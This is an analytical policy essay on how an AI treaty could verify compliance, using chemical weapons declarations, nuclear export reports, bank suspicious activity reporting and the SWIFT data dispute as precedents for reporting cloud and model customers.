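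The NSA, CISA and FBI want model developers to also compare activity with cloud platforms and services that resell many models, so that a campaign spread across several of them is easier to notice.

Companies have mostly been selective in what they report to government, and have sometimes added a request. OpenAI sent its accusations against DeepSeek to the House China committee in a memo on 12 February. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers about Alibaba, suggested that the United States "penalize bad behavior", and pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Neither company appears to have had a legal duty to report, and each chose what to include.

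A treaty body would need rules for what a provider must hand over and when. It might also need to ask the provider to preserve records before banning a copier's accounts, or even to delay the ban. Anthropic learned an unusual amount about MiniMax because it was watching before MiniMax released its new model, and a provider that blocks a copier at once loses the chance to learn as much. But the copier collects more answers each day the provider waits, so the provider may want to ban the accounts sooner than an inspector would.

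## Chemical and nuclear companies' reports to treaty inspectors

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to tell a government about their customers, while chemical companies have reporting duties under a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, a plant that makes more than a set amount of certain chemicals must declare its production to its own government. The government passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Exporters of nuclear equipment also report through their governments, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and their reports name the foreign buyer.

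### One plant's declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the most dangerous chemicals on three lists, called schedules. The negotiators chose these chemicals for their toxicity, their history of use in war and their commercial value, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a copy of a Commerce Department notice. A fourth class covers most other organic chemicals. A plant that makes these in bulk might be able to switch to making weapons, so inspectors want to know where such plants are.

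| Class | Example | Yearly amount above which a US site must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Unscheduled | Many ordinary industrial chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

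The Schedule 1 figure comes from CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 712*, and the Schedule 3 figure comes from Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 714*. Both are copies of the federal rules. The last row follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*.

An Ohio plant that made 500 tonnes of an unscheduled plastics additive in 2025 would have had to file a declaration by 28 February 2026, the same deadline that CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 713* gives for Schedule 2 sites. The declaration would have gone to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the rules for industry, while the State Department is the national authority, according to the bureau's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

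Governments then have until 31 March, 90 days after the end of the year, to send their declarations to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* also lists the deadlines for declaring planned activities, which are at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 and at least 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. The OPCW tracks who files, and its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records the status of declarations on 31 March 2026, when any still missing for 2024 were a year late.

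In the first three months of 2027, the OPCW will still be using the figures for 2025. If the Ohio plant makes less than 200 tonnes in 2026, it can notify the Bureau of Industry and Security on a special form by 14 December. Without this notice, inspectors might visit a plant that no longer meets the threshold for inspection.

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but companies did not file their first declarations until 2000. Congress passed the law requiring them to report in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published its rules on 30 December 1999. If national laws for an AI treaty took as long, several generations of models would be released before companies began reporting.

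### The inspection

Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year, most of them at plants that make unscheduled chemicals. It carried out fewer during the pandemic and planned 200 for each of 2024 and 2025. Governments have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites. If the OPCW picked 200 of these at random each year, a given plant would have about a one-in-three chance of being inspected at least once in ten years. But inspectors visit Schedule 1 sites much more often than others, so the Ohio plant's chance is lower.

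The plant would get at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspectors could normally stay for 24 hours. US officials would ask for the company's consent and seek a warrant if it refused. The visit would begin with a briefing that the plant prepares. The inspectors would then check that the declaration was accurate, that the plant's work was commercial, that the plant had no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and that nobody had diverted scheduled chemicals to another use.

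Much of the evidence inspectors use is physical. Making five hundred tonnes of an additive requires a predictable amount of raw material, and reactors and tanks of a certain size. A plant that made nerve agents would probably need corrosion-resistant equipment and unusually good ventilation, which are hard to hide from inspectors walking through the building. Inspectors also ask for production records, which they can compare with what they see.

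### How the OPCW protects companies' secrets

The first protection is to collect little information. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, allows the OPCW to require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time. For example, the declaration for unscheduled chemicals gives a site's output in broad bands, such as "under 1,000 tonnes" or "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes", and describes the site's main activities without listing every product. A competitor who saw the Ohio plant's entry would learn that the plant exists and is fairly small.

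The second protection is classification, which sorts sensitive documents into three levels called OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected and OPCW Highly Protected. The government that supplies a document has the final say over its level, according to OPCW (2008) guidance. The OPCW may release classified information only through approved procedures and only where the convention requires it. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only for one site can stay locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

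During a visit, the inspected government may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors to work in the least intrusive way that still lets them do their job. The government must still demonstrate compliance, so if it keeps inspectors out of a room, it has to satisfy them in some other way. US law also bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States and lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Inspections would be worth much less if every country claimed the right to refuse them on those grounds.

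The Annex requires the OPCW to routinely give member governments each other's annual declarations, even classified ones, so that they can satisfy themselves that everyone is complying. Sharing an entry does little harm when it is a tonnage range, but would do much more if it were a list of customers.

If somebody leaks a secret, the director-general investigates, under procedures last revised by OPCW (2017). The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears disputes between a member state and the organisation. The OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose, but the US law that implements the treaty lets American companies that lose trade secrets claim compensation from their own government.

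### What companies feared and what happened

American opponents of ratification warned that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets and search private property without a warrant. The main US chemical industry association still supported the treaty. It had helped work out the inspection rules, which governments had tested in trial inspections at real plants. It also wanted to protect exports. The convention restricts members' trade in some chemicals with non-members, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies about $600 million a year in exports. A treaty on AI might win over cloud companies in the same way if members agreed to rent large clusters only to customers in member states.

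UNIDIR concluded in 2003 that the industry's fears had not come true, and that still seems right. There appears to be no public case of an OPCW inspector passing a company's secrets to a competitor, though a company that lost secrets this way would have little reason to publicize it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Impact of Chemical Weapons Convention Under Review*, the US Commerce Department must tell Congress every year whether the treaty's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are significantly harming American companies. This review gives companies a useful, regular way to complain, but it covers access to a few very dangerous chemicals, not the safety of ordinary business secrets.

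The OPCW's known security problems have involved states and weapons investigations, not companies' declarations. In 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to break into the organisation's network from a car parked nearby. In 2020 an inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over its investigation of an attack in Syria. A database of the customers of the world's largest AI providers would be at least as tempting to an intelligence service as the OPCW's network.

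How well the declarations catch cheats is less clear. Routine industry inspections have not publicly exposed a secret weapons programme. That may be because no member has tried to hide one in a declared commercial plant, because the prospect of inspection deters them, or because inspectors have missed it. Syria and Russia, the best-known suspected violators, relied on state facilities. A government that wanted to break an AI treaty might likewise avoid declared commercial clouds. The declarations would then at least have forced it to build its own data centre.

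### Nuclear exports and the buyer's name

The IAEA at first focused on nuclear material at sites that governments had declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, its members agreed on an extra set of reports and visits called the Additional Protocol. By mid-2024, according to the IAEA, the protocol was in force in 142 states, and 191 states had safeguards agreements, the basic inspection treaties, with the agency.

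The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* requires governments to report exports of listed equipment and materials, such as reactor parts. Suppose a company in Pennsylvania ships zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, to a factory in South Korea. The company fills in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Form AP-13 Exports of Specified Equipment and Non-Nuclear Material*, giving the quantity, the date, and the importing company's name and street address. The form is due within 15 days of the end of the quarter, and the US government then reports to the IAEA. Companies that work on the nuclear fuel cycle also file an annual report by 31 January, according to the bureau's *U.S. Additional Protocol*.

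This is a closer precedent for an AI treaty than the chemical declarations are. A private company reports a named foreign customer, the customer has no say in it, and the name reaches an international body every few months. The IAEA can also ask the South Korean government to confirm the import, which gives it accounts of the same sale from two governments.

The reports have large gaps, however. Around 2010, Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues complained in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards* that governments had to report imports only when asked. This surprised them, because inspectors assessing a country most want to know what it has bought. The export reports also left out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and nobody had revised the lists of reportable goods since the mid-1990s. An AI treaty that listed particular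 chips or models would go out of date much sooner.

Janssens and colleagues expected companies to object that wider reporting would expose them to industrial espionage. They answered that companies had raised the same worry about nuclear inspections in the late 1960s and that the negotiators had overcome it. They also thought some exporters might come to treat full disclosure as a mark of quality, which seems optimistic for a cloud company whose customers pay it partly for confidentiality.

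IAEA analysts compare the reports with customs statistics, trade databases and industry websites. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how they look for differences in quantities, dates, addresses and descriptions. If a government declares that it exported 10 tonnes of a material and its neighbour's customs office recorded 14, the IAEA can ask the government about the mismatch, which may be a clerical error, or send inspectors.

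*Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018) reports that in 2017 IAEA analysts gave about 90 trade reports to the teams that evaluate individual countries. Baute and Ardhammar both worked for the IAEA, so their conclusion that trade analysis had strengthened inspections is not independent. According to *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues, 2021), the reports help the agency judge whether a country's declarations are complete and how quickly the country could make material for a bomb. The estimate of speed influences how often inspectors visit. Company data can therefore be valuable even if it never proves a violation.

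### The enquiries that companies turn down

Export reports cover only goods that are actually exported. Suppose a trading firm in Dubai emails a small German manufacturer to order 500 specialised vacuum valves and will not say who will use them. If the manufacturer refuses, neither it nor customs has an export to record. But if manufacturers in Sweden and Japan received and refused the same request that week, the three refusals together might reveal that a government is trying to buy parts for a uranium enrichment plant.

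The IAEA tried to collect such information after December 2003, when Libya's secret weapons programme came to light along with the international network that supplied it. In November 2004 the agency set up a unit to study nuclear trade, and in 2006 the unit began an outreach programme for governments and companies. The reasoning, described in *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), was that a government with a secret programme has to buy sensitive goods on the open market, and its enquiries leave traces even when the seller says no.

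By the end of 2007 the agency had approached some 20 states. Several were already passing on refused export licences and enquiries that companies had not answered. Tarvainen, who ran the unit, did not say how many enquiries there had been or give an example of a programme they had exposed. The IAEA does not appear to have published such figures since. The 90 reports of 2017 drew on many sources, so they cannot show how much the unanswered enquiries contributed.

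The programme could not compel anyone to provide this information. The IAEA's staff had wanted its governing board to ask every member state to provide it voluntarily, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on any recommendation. The agency had to make private arrangements with one government at a time. It also did not regularly receive the notices of refused exports that exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group send each other.

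Firms were wary of reporting because a report might give away commercial secrets or lead to a prosecution, even if they had refused the order, according to the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*. The article draws on a King's College London project that worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies over two years. It found that firms were often keen to help if they could do so cheaply and in confidence. It proposed that a neutral organisation, such as a university, collect the enquiries and remove anything that identified the company.

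Cost was also a problem. In a 2009 British government survey of more than 500 exporters, 82% said complying with export controls cost them between 1% and 10% of revenue, and 12% said it cost more. Spector and Murauskaite (2014) found that small and medium-sized firms seemed to be the most frequent targets of illicit nuclear buyers and might lack the resources for thorough checks. These firms were therefore often the least able to report such buyers.

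### What an AI treaty could borrow

Having companies report to governments, which then report to inspectors, works, but the most useful idea to borrow may be the reporting of refused enquiries. If several cloud providers told a treaty body about the customers they had turned away, it might notice that one buyer was asking for 5,000 chips in each of eight countries. The November 2026 chip rule does not require such reports. Small resellers would probably be the companies that most needed to take part, as in the nuclear trade.

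The reporting timetable for chemicals is too slow for AI training runs. A 90-day run that began on 1 January 2025 would have ended around the start of April, but under the chemical rules inspectors might not have learned of it until 31 March 2026, about a year later. Quarterly reports like those for nuclear exports would shorten the wait to a few months, but any model trained or copied in that time would still exist.

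The greater difficulty is checking the reports. Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips and read the electricity meter, much as they would weigh a chemical plant's stocks. From this they can work out how much computing the building could have done, but not for whom. A dishonest provider could rent 20,000 chips to one laboratory and report 20 invented customers with 1,000 each, and the chip count and meter reading would still be consistent with its report.

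Inspectors would have to compare the provider's accounts with other records, such as bank payments, company registers and tax returns, to expose the fabrication. They could also ask the 20 customers' governments whether the companies existed, much as the IAEA asks an importing country to confirm a sale. But Tarvainen warned that a government involved in secret nuclear work will not declare it. Similarly, a government that had set up a front company would vouch for it.

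Nuclear analysts can also use customs records of goods that cross borders, but customs officers don't record computing rentals or requests to a model API. After a month, once an API provider has deleted the prompts, there may be very little left to compare with its report. A provider and its government could agree on a false account more easily than a chemical company could disguise a factory.

On the other hand, inspectors under an AI treaty would probably have fewer sites to visit. If only the largest data centres had to declare, inspectors might see each one every year instead of once in several decades. They could photograph the hardware, copy the allocation records on the spot and compare them with the provider's next report. Frequent visits would make inventing customers riskier, since the provider would have to keep its false story consistent for years.

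### The price of a customer list

An AI provider's report would mostly describe its customers, so it would be valuable to the provider's competitors. If a rival learned that a drug company in Basel had tripled its use of a particular model, it could try to win that company's business. If it learned that a laboratory had rented 30,000 chips from January to March, it could estimate the size of the laboratory's next model and guess when to expect it.

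The nuclear export form does name the buyer, but the comparison makes reporting AI customers look easier than it would be. Governments usually know about nuclear sales already because the exporter needed a licence. These sales are also relatively few, and a utility seldom minds others knowing that it bought reactor parts, whereas a start-up may not want anyone to know that it is training a model at all.

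Reporting in broad bands, as in the chemical declarations, would hide some of this, but it would also make it hard to add up a customer's use across providers. Suppose a laboratory splits a run between two companies, using about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at each. With exact figures, an inspector can add them and find that the total, about 1.2 × 10²⁶, breaks a cap of 10²⁶. If each company reports only a band of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the total could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and the inspector cannot tell whether the laboratory broke the cap.

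Negotiators would therefore have to give inspectors fairly exact figures and restrict who sees them. The IAEA is a better model for this than the OPCW because it keeps what governments report under the Additional Protocol largely to its own staff. The OPCW routinely circulates declarations, which in this case would give every member government a list of its rivals' customers, and some of those governments own AI companies or work closely with them. The drawback of the IAEA's approach is that other members have to trust its staff's conclusions because they cannot examine the reports.

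The chemical rule that lets sensitive papers stay locked up at the site might reduce the risk further, because the treaty body would not hold a customer list that could leak. Inspectors would read the names at the provider's office and take away only what they needed to pursue a discrepancy. But the provider or its government would keep the records between visits and could alter them. To guard against this, the inspectors might take a digital fingerprint of the records, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone edits them. The fingerprint could not show that the original entries were true.

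## Suspicious activity reports from banks

Chemical and nuclear companies mostly declare what they make or ship, whether or not anything looks wrong. Banks similarly report large cash transactions, but they must also tell the government when a customer's conduct looks suspicious. A law requiring AI companies to report suspected treaty violations would probably resemble the duty to report suspicions, and governments have decades of experience with the problems of that duty.

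### From a bank to a foreign government

The US system is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to a rulemaking notice from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026), the Patriot Act of 2001 made anti-money-laundering programs compulsory and added a duty to identify customers.

Suppose a company opens an account at a bank in Chicago and says it imports furniture. The bank verifies the company and its beneficial owners, and its software monitors the account. Six months later, dozens of unrelated people pay money into the account, and the company forwards it to a firm in Cyprus the same day. The software raises an alert, and an employee investigates. If she finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN and must not tell the customer.

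FinCEN is the US financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects these reports, analyses them and makes them available to investigators. Its British counterpart is part of the National Crime Agency, which sends the most sensitive reports to specific investigators and lets police forces search most of the rest.

If FinCEN wants to know who owns the firm in Cyprus, it can ask the Cypriot financial intelligence unit through the Egmont Group, a network of more than 180 such units. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, requires each country to have a unit with the power to share abroad what it can obtain at home, on condition of reciprocity (*Recommendation 40*, as copied by the FATF's Caribbean affiliate, CFATF). The FATF also reviews countries' laws and their results, and publicly lists countries that fall short. In this it resembles a verification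 body, but it does not receive banks' reports about their customers.

### Where the reports stop

Most reports stay with the national unit. American firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That year FinCEN answered 1,115 requests from foreign units and sent 359 unrequested disclosures. One disclosure can draw on many reports, so these figures do not give the exact share of reports that cross a border, but that share is clearly small.

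The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) require member units to cooperate, but a unit requesting information must make a specific request and explain why it wants the information. A guide from the Egmont Group (2025) adds that a foreign element in a suspicious activity report should not automatically lead to a request. A unit may refuse to help if the requesting unit cannot protect the information or does not share information in return. The recipient may use the information only for the approved purpose and needs the sender's consent to pass it on for any other purpose.

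A treaty body would have no standing in this network because it is not a financial intelligence unit and a forbidden training run is not money laundering. Even if the Egmont Group admitted it, the rules discourage broad queries such as a request for information on every large foreign customer of a cloud provider.

The rules also encourage units to give at least a partial answer within 30 business days. An API provider may already have deleted the prompts by then.

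More seriously, the network depends on both governments wanting to catch the criminal. A government that had set up a front company could vouch for it, as it could when answering an enquiry about nuclear imports.

Under Egmont rules, a financial intelligence unit may not refuse a request for information merely because of bank secrecy laws, although lawyers' privileged information is protected. This rule would be worth copying in an AI treaty, which could provide that commercial confidentiality justifies restricting who sees a record but not withholding it.

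The Egmont Group is preparing a plan that could make it mandatory to share some information more systematically, according to the Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. US guidance currently restricts sharing even within a single bank. Banks generally may not show a SAR to their own staff abroad, with exceptions such as a foreign head office, according to the law firm McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*.

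### How much banks report, and what it costs

In the 2025 fiscal year, American firms filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which cover cash transactions above $10,000, in addition to the 4.8 million SARs. Firms in Britain filed 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Banks filed about 85% of them, based on the annexes to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*.

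The best figures on how much the reports are used concern the cash declarations. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open only 5.4% of the declarations filed from 2014 to 2023. The figure is imprecise because some agencies use copies on their own systems, an officer can read a summary without opening the report, and an officer who downloads 5,000 reports at once may read none of them.

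FinCEN's annual review does not give the percentage of SARs that help law enforcement, and that figure would be hard to calculate. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases. In Britain, the Home Office's progress report *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) estimated that SARs had helped the authorities deny suspected criminals £230.4 million in assets in the year to March 2023, or 36% of the total.

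GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks whose direct costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Small cloud resellers would probably also bear a disproportionate burden if they had the same duties as Amazon.

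FinCEN once estimated that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a SAR. At that rate, 4.8 million reports a year would take between 2.4 million and 14.4 million hours, not counting the time employees spend investigating alerts they dismiss.

### Why large penalties can make reports worse

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts argued that punishing banks more severely for failing to report can leave governments with less information. The title refers to the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

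Takáts modelled one bank, one government and one money transfer. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a signal that is usually right about whether the money is dirty. It can also pay to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If the bank doesn't file and the government later proves that the transfer was money laundering, the bank pays a fine. There is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

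A bank with a reassuring signal therefore compares two costs. It will report anyway if

q × I × F > c,

where q is the chance that the transfer is laundering despite the signal, I is the chance that investigators would discover this, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a warning about 9 of the 10 laundering transfers and, wrongly, about 99 of the 990 legitimate ones. If it reports only these 108, about 8% of its reports are right. One laundering transfer remains among the other 892, so q is 1/892. If investigators would discover that transfer 5% of the time and a report costs $100, any fine above about $1.8 million makes it cheaper to report all 1,000 transfers. Only 1% of the reports are then right, the same rate the government would get by choosing transfers at random.

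Raising fines therefore increases prosecutions at first and then reduces them. When fines are very low, the bank does not monitor transfers. When they are somewhat higher, it monitors transfers and reports the ones that look bad, so prosecutions increase. Above a certain point, it reports everything, and prosecutions fall back to their original level, although the bank is now paying for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody.

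The cost of filing discourages pointless reports. If filing is too cheap compared with monitoring, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. This is a particular worry with AI companies, whose software could file reports automatically. If a report costs $1 instead of $100, the critical fine in the example falls from $1.8 million to about $18,000.

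Takáts proposed lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. He also concluded that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and banks already fear discovery. Governments that regarded a breach of an AI treaty as catastrophic would probably be tempted to raise fines instead.

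### The evidence for and against the model

US figures from the years before the paper fit the model. FinCEN's penalties for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Meanwhile, federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

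This is suggestive, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators' new priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of money laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant.

The best evidence against his model comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections, using confidential data on the quality of their reports. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This does not refute the model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting, because Italian banks may not have reached the point where more pressure does harm. Inspectors can also show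 a bank what it is doing wrong, which a fine alone does not do.

Two of Takáts's assumptions are especially doubtful. A real SAR contains a written account of what happened, so investigators can tell a strong report from a weak one. Takáts also left out the money a bank earns from the customer. A cloud company that reports a laboratory may lose a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, so it may take a large penalty just to make the company report honestly. His warning seems to apply better to a model API with a million small customers, where losing one costs the provider almost nothing.

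US penalties have since become much larger. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank. In April 2026 it proposed a reform that moves somewhat in the direction Takáts recommended. According to FinCEN's summary (2026), banks could concentrate on their riskiest business. FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report everything (JD Supra, *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026).

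### A hypothetical million AI accounts

Even a provider with no fear of penalties would send many false reports, because violations would be rare. Suppose that an AI company has 1,000,000 foreign accounts and that 500 of them are used to violate the treaty, for example in a forbidden attempt to copy its model. If its detector catches 90% of these accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 450 accounts correctly and 9,995 wrongly.

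The detector finds 450 of the 500 guilty accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,500 innocent accounts, which is 9,995. The company files 10,445 reports, and about 4% of them are correct. This share is low even though the detector is fairly good, because there are 1,999 innocent accounts for every guilty one. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Correct reports | False reports | Share correct |
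|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| The detector catches every violating account | 500 | 9,995 | 4.8% |
| The false alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 450 | About 1,000 | 31% |
| The false alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 450 | About 100 | 82% |
| Fear of fines makes the company flag more: it catches 98% but wrongly flags 10% | 490 | 99,950 | 0.5% |
| The company reports only large linked groups | 9 | About 20 | 31% |

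Reducing false alarms greatly improves the reports, but catching more violators hardly helps. In the fifth row, which shows the effect Takáts feared, the company finds 40 more violating accounts but reports nearly 90,000 more innocent ones.

The last row also assumes that the company can link accounts by shared payment details and similar traffic, as Anthropic does. Suppose it finds 2,000 groups of 50 accounts each, and the violators control 10 of these groups. If the same error rates apply to whole groups, the company reports 9 guilty groups and about 20 innocent ones. An inspector would have about 29 files to read instead of 10,445, and the 9 correct ones would still cover 450 accounts.

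The improvement comes from ignoring the 900,000 accounts that do not belong to a large group. If the company also treated each of those as a group of one, it would wrongly flag about 9,000 of them and lose the benefit. A violator can therefore escape detection by keeping its accounts from being linked. An error about a group also affects more accounts, since the one guilty group that the detector misses contains 50.

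Groups should also be easier to judge than single accounts, because they provide more evidence. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts, and its errors are independent, only about one in 7,000 innocent groups of 50 accounts would have five or more flagged. In practice the errors would not be independent. If a translation company uses 50 accounts for the same unusual job, a detector that wrongly flags one of them will probably flag them all.

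The company would also need to learn which of its reports were right. Banks often do not find out, and the National Crime Agency, for example, does not routinely tell firms what became of their reports. Providers would find it hard to reduce their false-alarm rate, which matters most, if a treaty body never told them which reports were false alarms.

### Reports as a searchable archive

Defenders of bank reporting reply that most reports don't need to start a case to be useful, because investigators mainly search them once they have a suspect. Suppose police arrest a smuggler and find a business card for a small import company. They search FinCEN's database for the company and find a report that a bank filed two years earlier. Nobody acted on it then, but it names the company's real owner and a second bank account.

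American agencies searched the archive more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. At the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, only 11.7% of the investigations opened that year began with a bank filing, but 88.6% of all those opened had a filing associated with the main suspect. The division's chief, Guy Ficco, called the filings "essential puzzle pieces" in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

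This is a good reply to anyone who judges reports only by how many lead directly to a prosecution. It also weakens the crying wolf argument, since an officer who searches for a name can ignore the millions of reports about other people. But an association between a filing and a suspect does not show that the filing helped the investigation, because people under investigation for financial crimes are likely to have unusual bank accounts anyway. In FinCEN's user survey, 91% of respondents called the data valuable, but GAO has found these surveys unreliable.

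Declarations can also serve as an archive, and they make suspicion reports more useful. Criminals who know about the $10,000 threshold often split their cash into smaller deposits, which looks suspicious. American firms reported such conduct more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023. An AI treaty could combine the two by making providers declare every large rental of computing and report customers who seem to be deliberately staying just below the threshold.

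Negotiators would have to keep the treaty's reporting threshold up to date. The United States set its $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash transaction reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

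An archive is most useful to an investigator who already has a name. A treaty inspector might get a company's name from a defector, an intelligence service or a data centre's records, and could then ask whether any provider had served it. The United States lets investigators ask banks a similar question without waiting for a report. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN sent financial institutions 1,065 requests to search their records for people suspected of money laundering or terrorism. The requests covered 6,883 suspects and produced 64,259 matches. Some foreign police forces can use this procedure through FinCEN.

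With such searches, a treaty body would not have to collect reports on thousands of innocent customers in advance. But the searches would work only while the providers still had the records, and they would not find a front company that nobody had yet connected with a government.

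## User privacy and the transfer of SWIFT bank data to the United States

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained bank data in bulk from SWIFT, a Belgian company. Unlike suspicion reports, this data was mostly about people nobody suspected. The resulting dispute with Europe led to a formal agreement in 2010. This episode is probably the best guide to how Europeans would react if AI companies passed their records abroad, and to how a treaty could make that lawful.

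### From secret subpoenas to an agreement

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries payment instructions between banks. It handled 2.5 billion messages in 2005, 1.6 billion of them for Europe. The messages name the payer and the payee, and some types have room for free text. At the time, SWIFT kept every message for 124 days at two identical data centres, one in the EU and one in the United States, so it stored a copy in America even when a customer in Lyon paid a supplier in Milan.

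The US Treasury used subpoenas to get data from the American copies. SWIFT obeyed 64 subpoenas between late 2001 and 2006, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national privacy authorities. The subpoenas covered messages connected with lists of countries, over periods of up to several weeks. SWIFT copied the data into a "black box" owned by the US government, where the Treasury searched it. SWIFT had privately negotiated some limits on this, but neither SWIFT nor the banks told the people whose payments were involved, and SWIFT did not ask the Belgian privacy authority for permission.

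Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September the Belgian authority found a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European data protection principles. In November the Working Party also concluded that the transfers were illegal. SWIFT had collected the data to carry payments, and supplying it on this scale for terrorism investigations was incompatible with that purpose. The controls SWIFT had negotiated could not replace independent scrutiny.

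In a press release copied in beSpacific's *Processing of Personal Data By SWIFTand EU Data Protection Opinion*, SWIFT replied that it had obeyed mandatory orders for limited sets of data and had obtained "extraordinary protections". This defence had some merit, because a company with a data centre in the United States cannot simply ignore an American subpoena, and only governments could remove the conflict between American and European law.

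The EU and the United States reached a first arrangement in 2007. SWIFT then announced that from January 2010 it would store messages between EU countries only in Europe, which would have cut the US Treasury off from much of the data. The United States therefore asked for a new deal, and EU governments signed an interim one on 30 November 2009, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010). The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect the next day, gave the Parliament the power to block it.

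On 11 February 2010 the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. Mondo Visione's *SWIFT* (2010), a copy of the Parliament's press release, records the debate. Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, the Dutch member in charge of the file, accepted that investigators needed bank data but called the rules on transfer and storage disproportionate. She also complained that the EU was outsourcing its security to the United States without reciprocity. Cecilia Malmström, the EU's home affairs commissioner, had warned that a rejection would seriously threaten Europeans' security. The EU and the United States negotiated a revised agreement, which the Parliament approved in July and which took effect on 1 August 2010.

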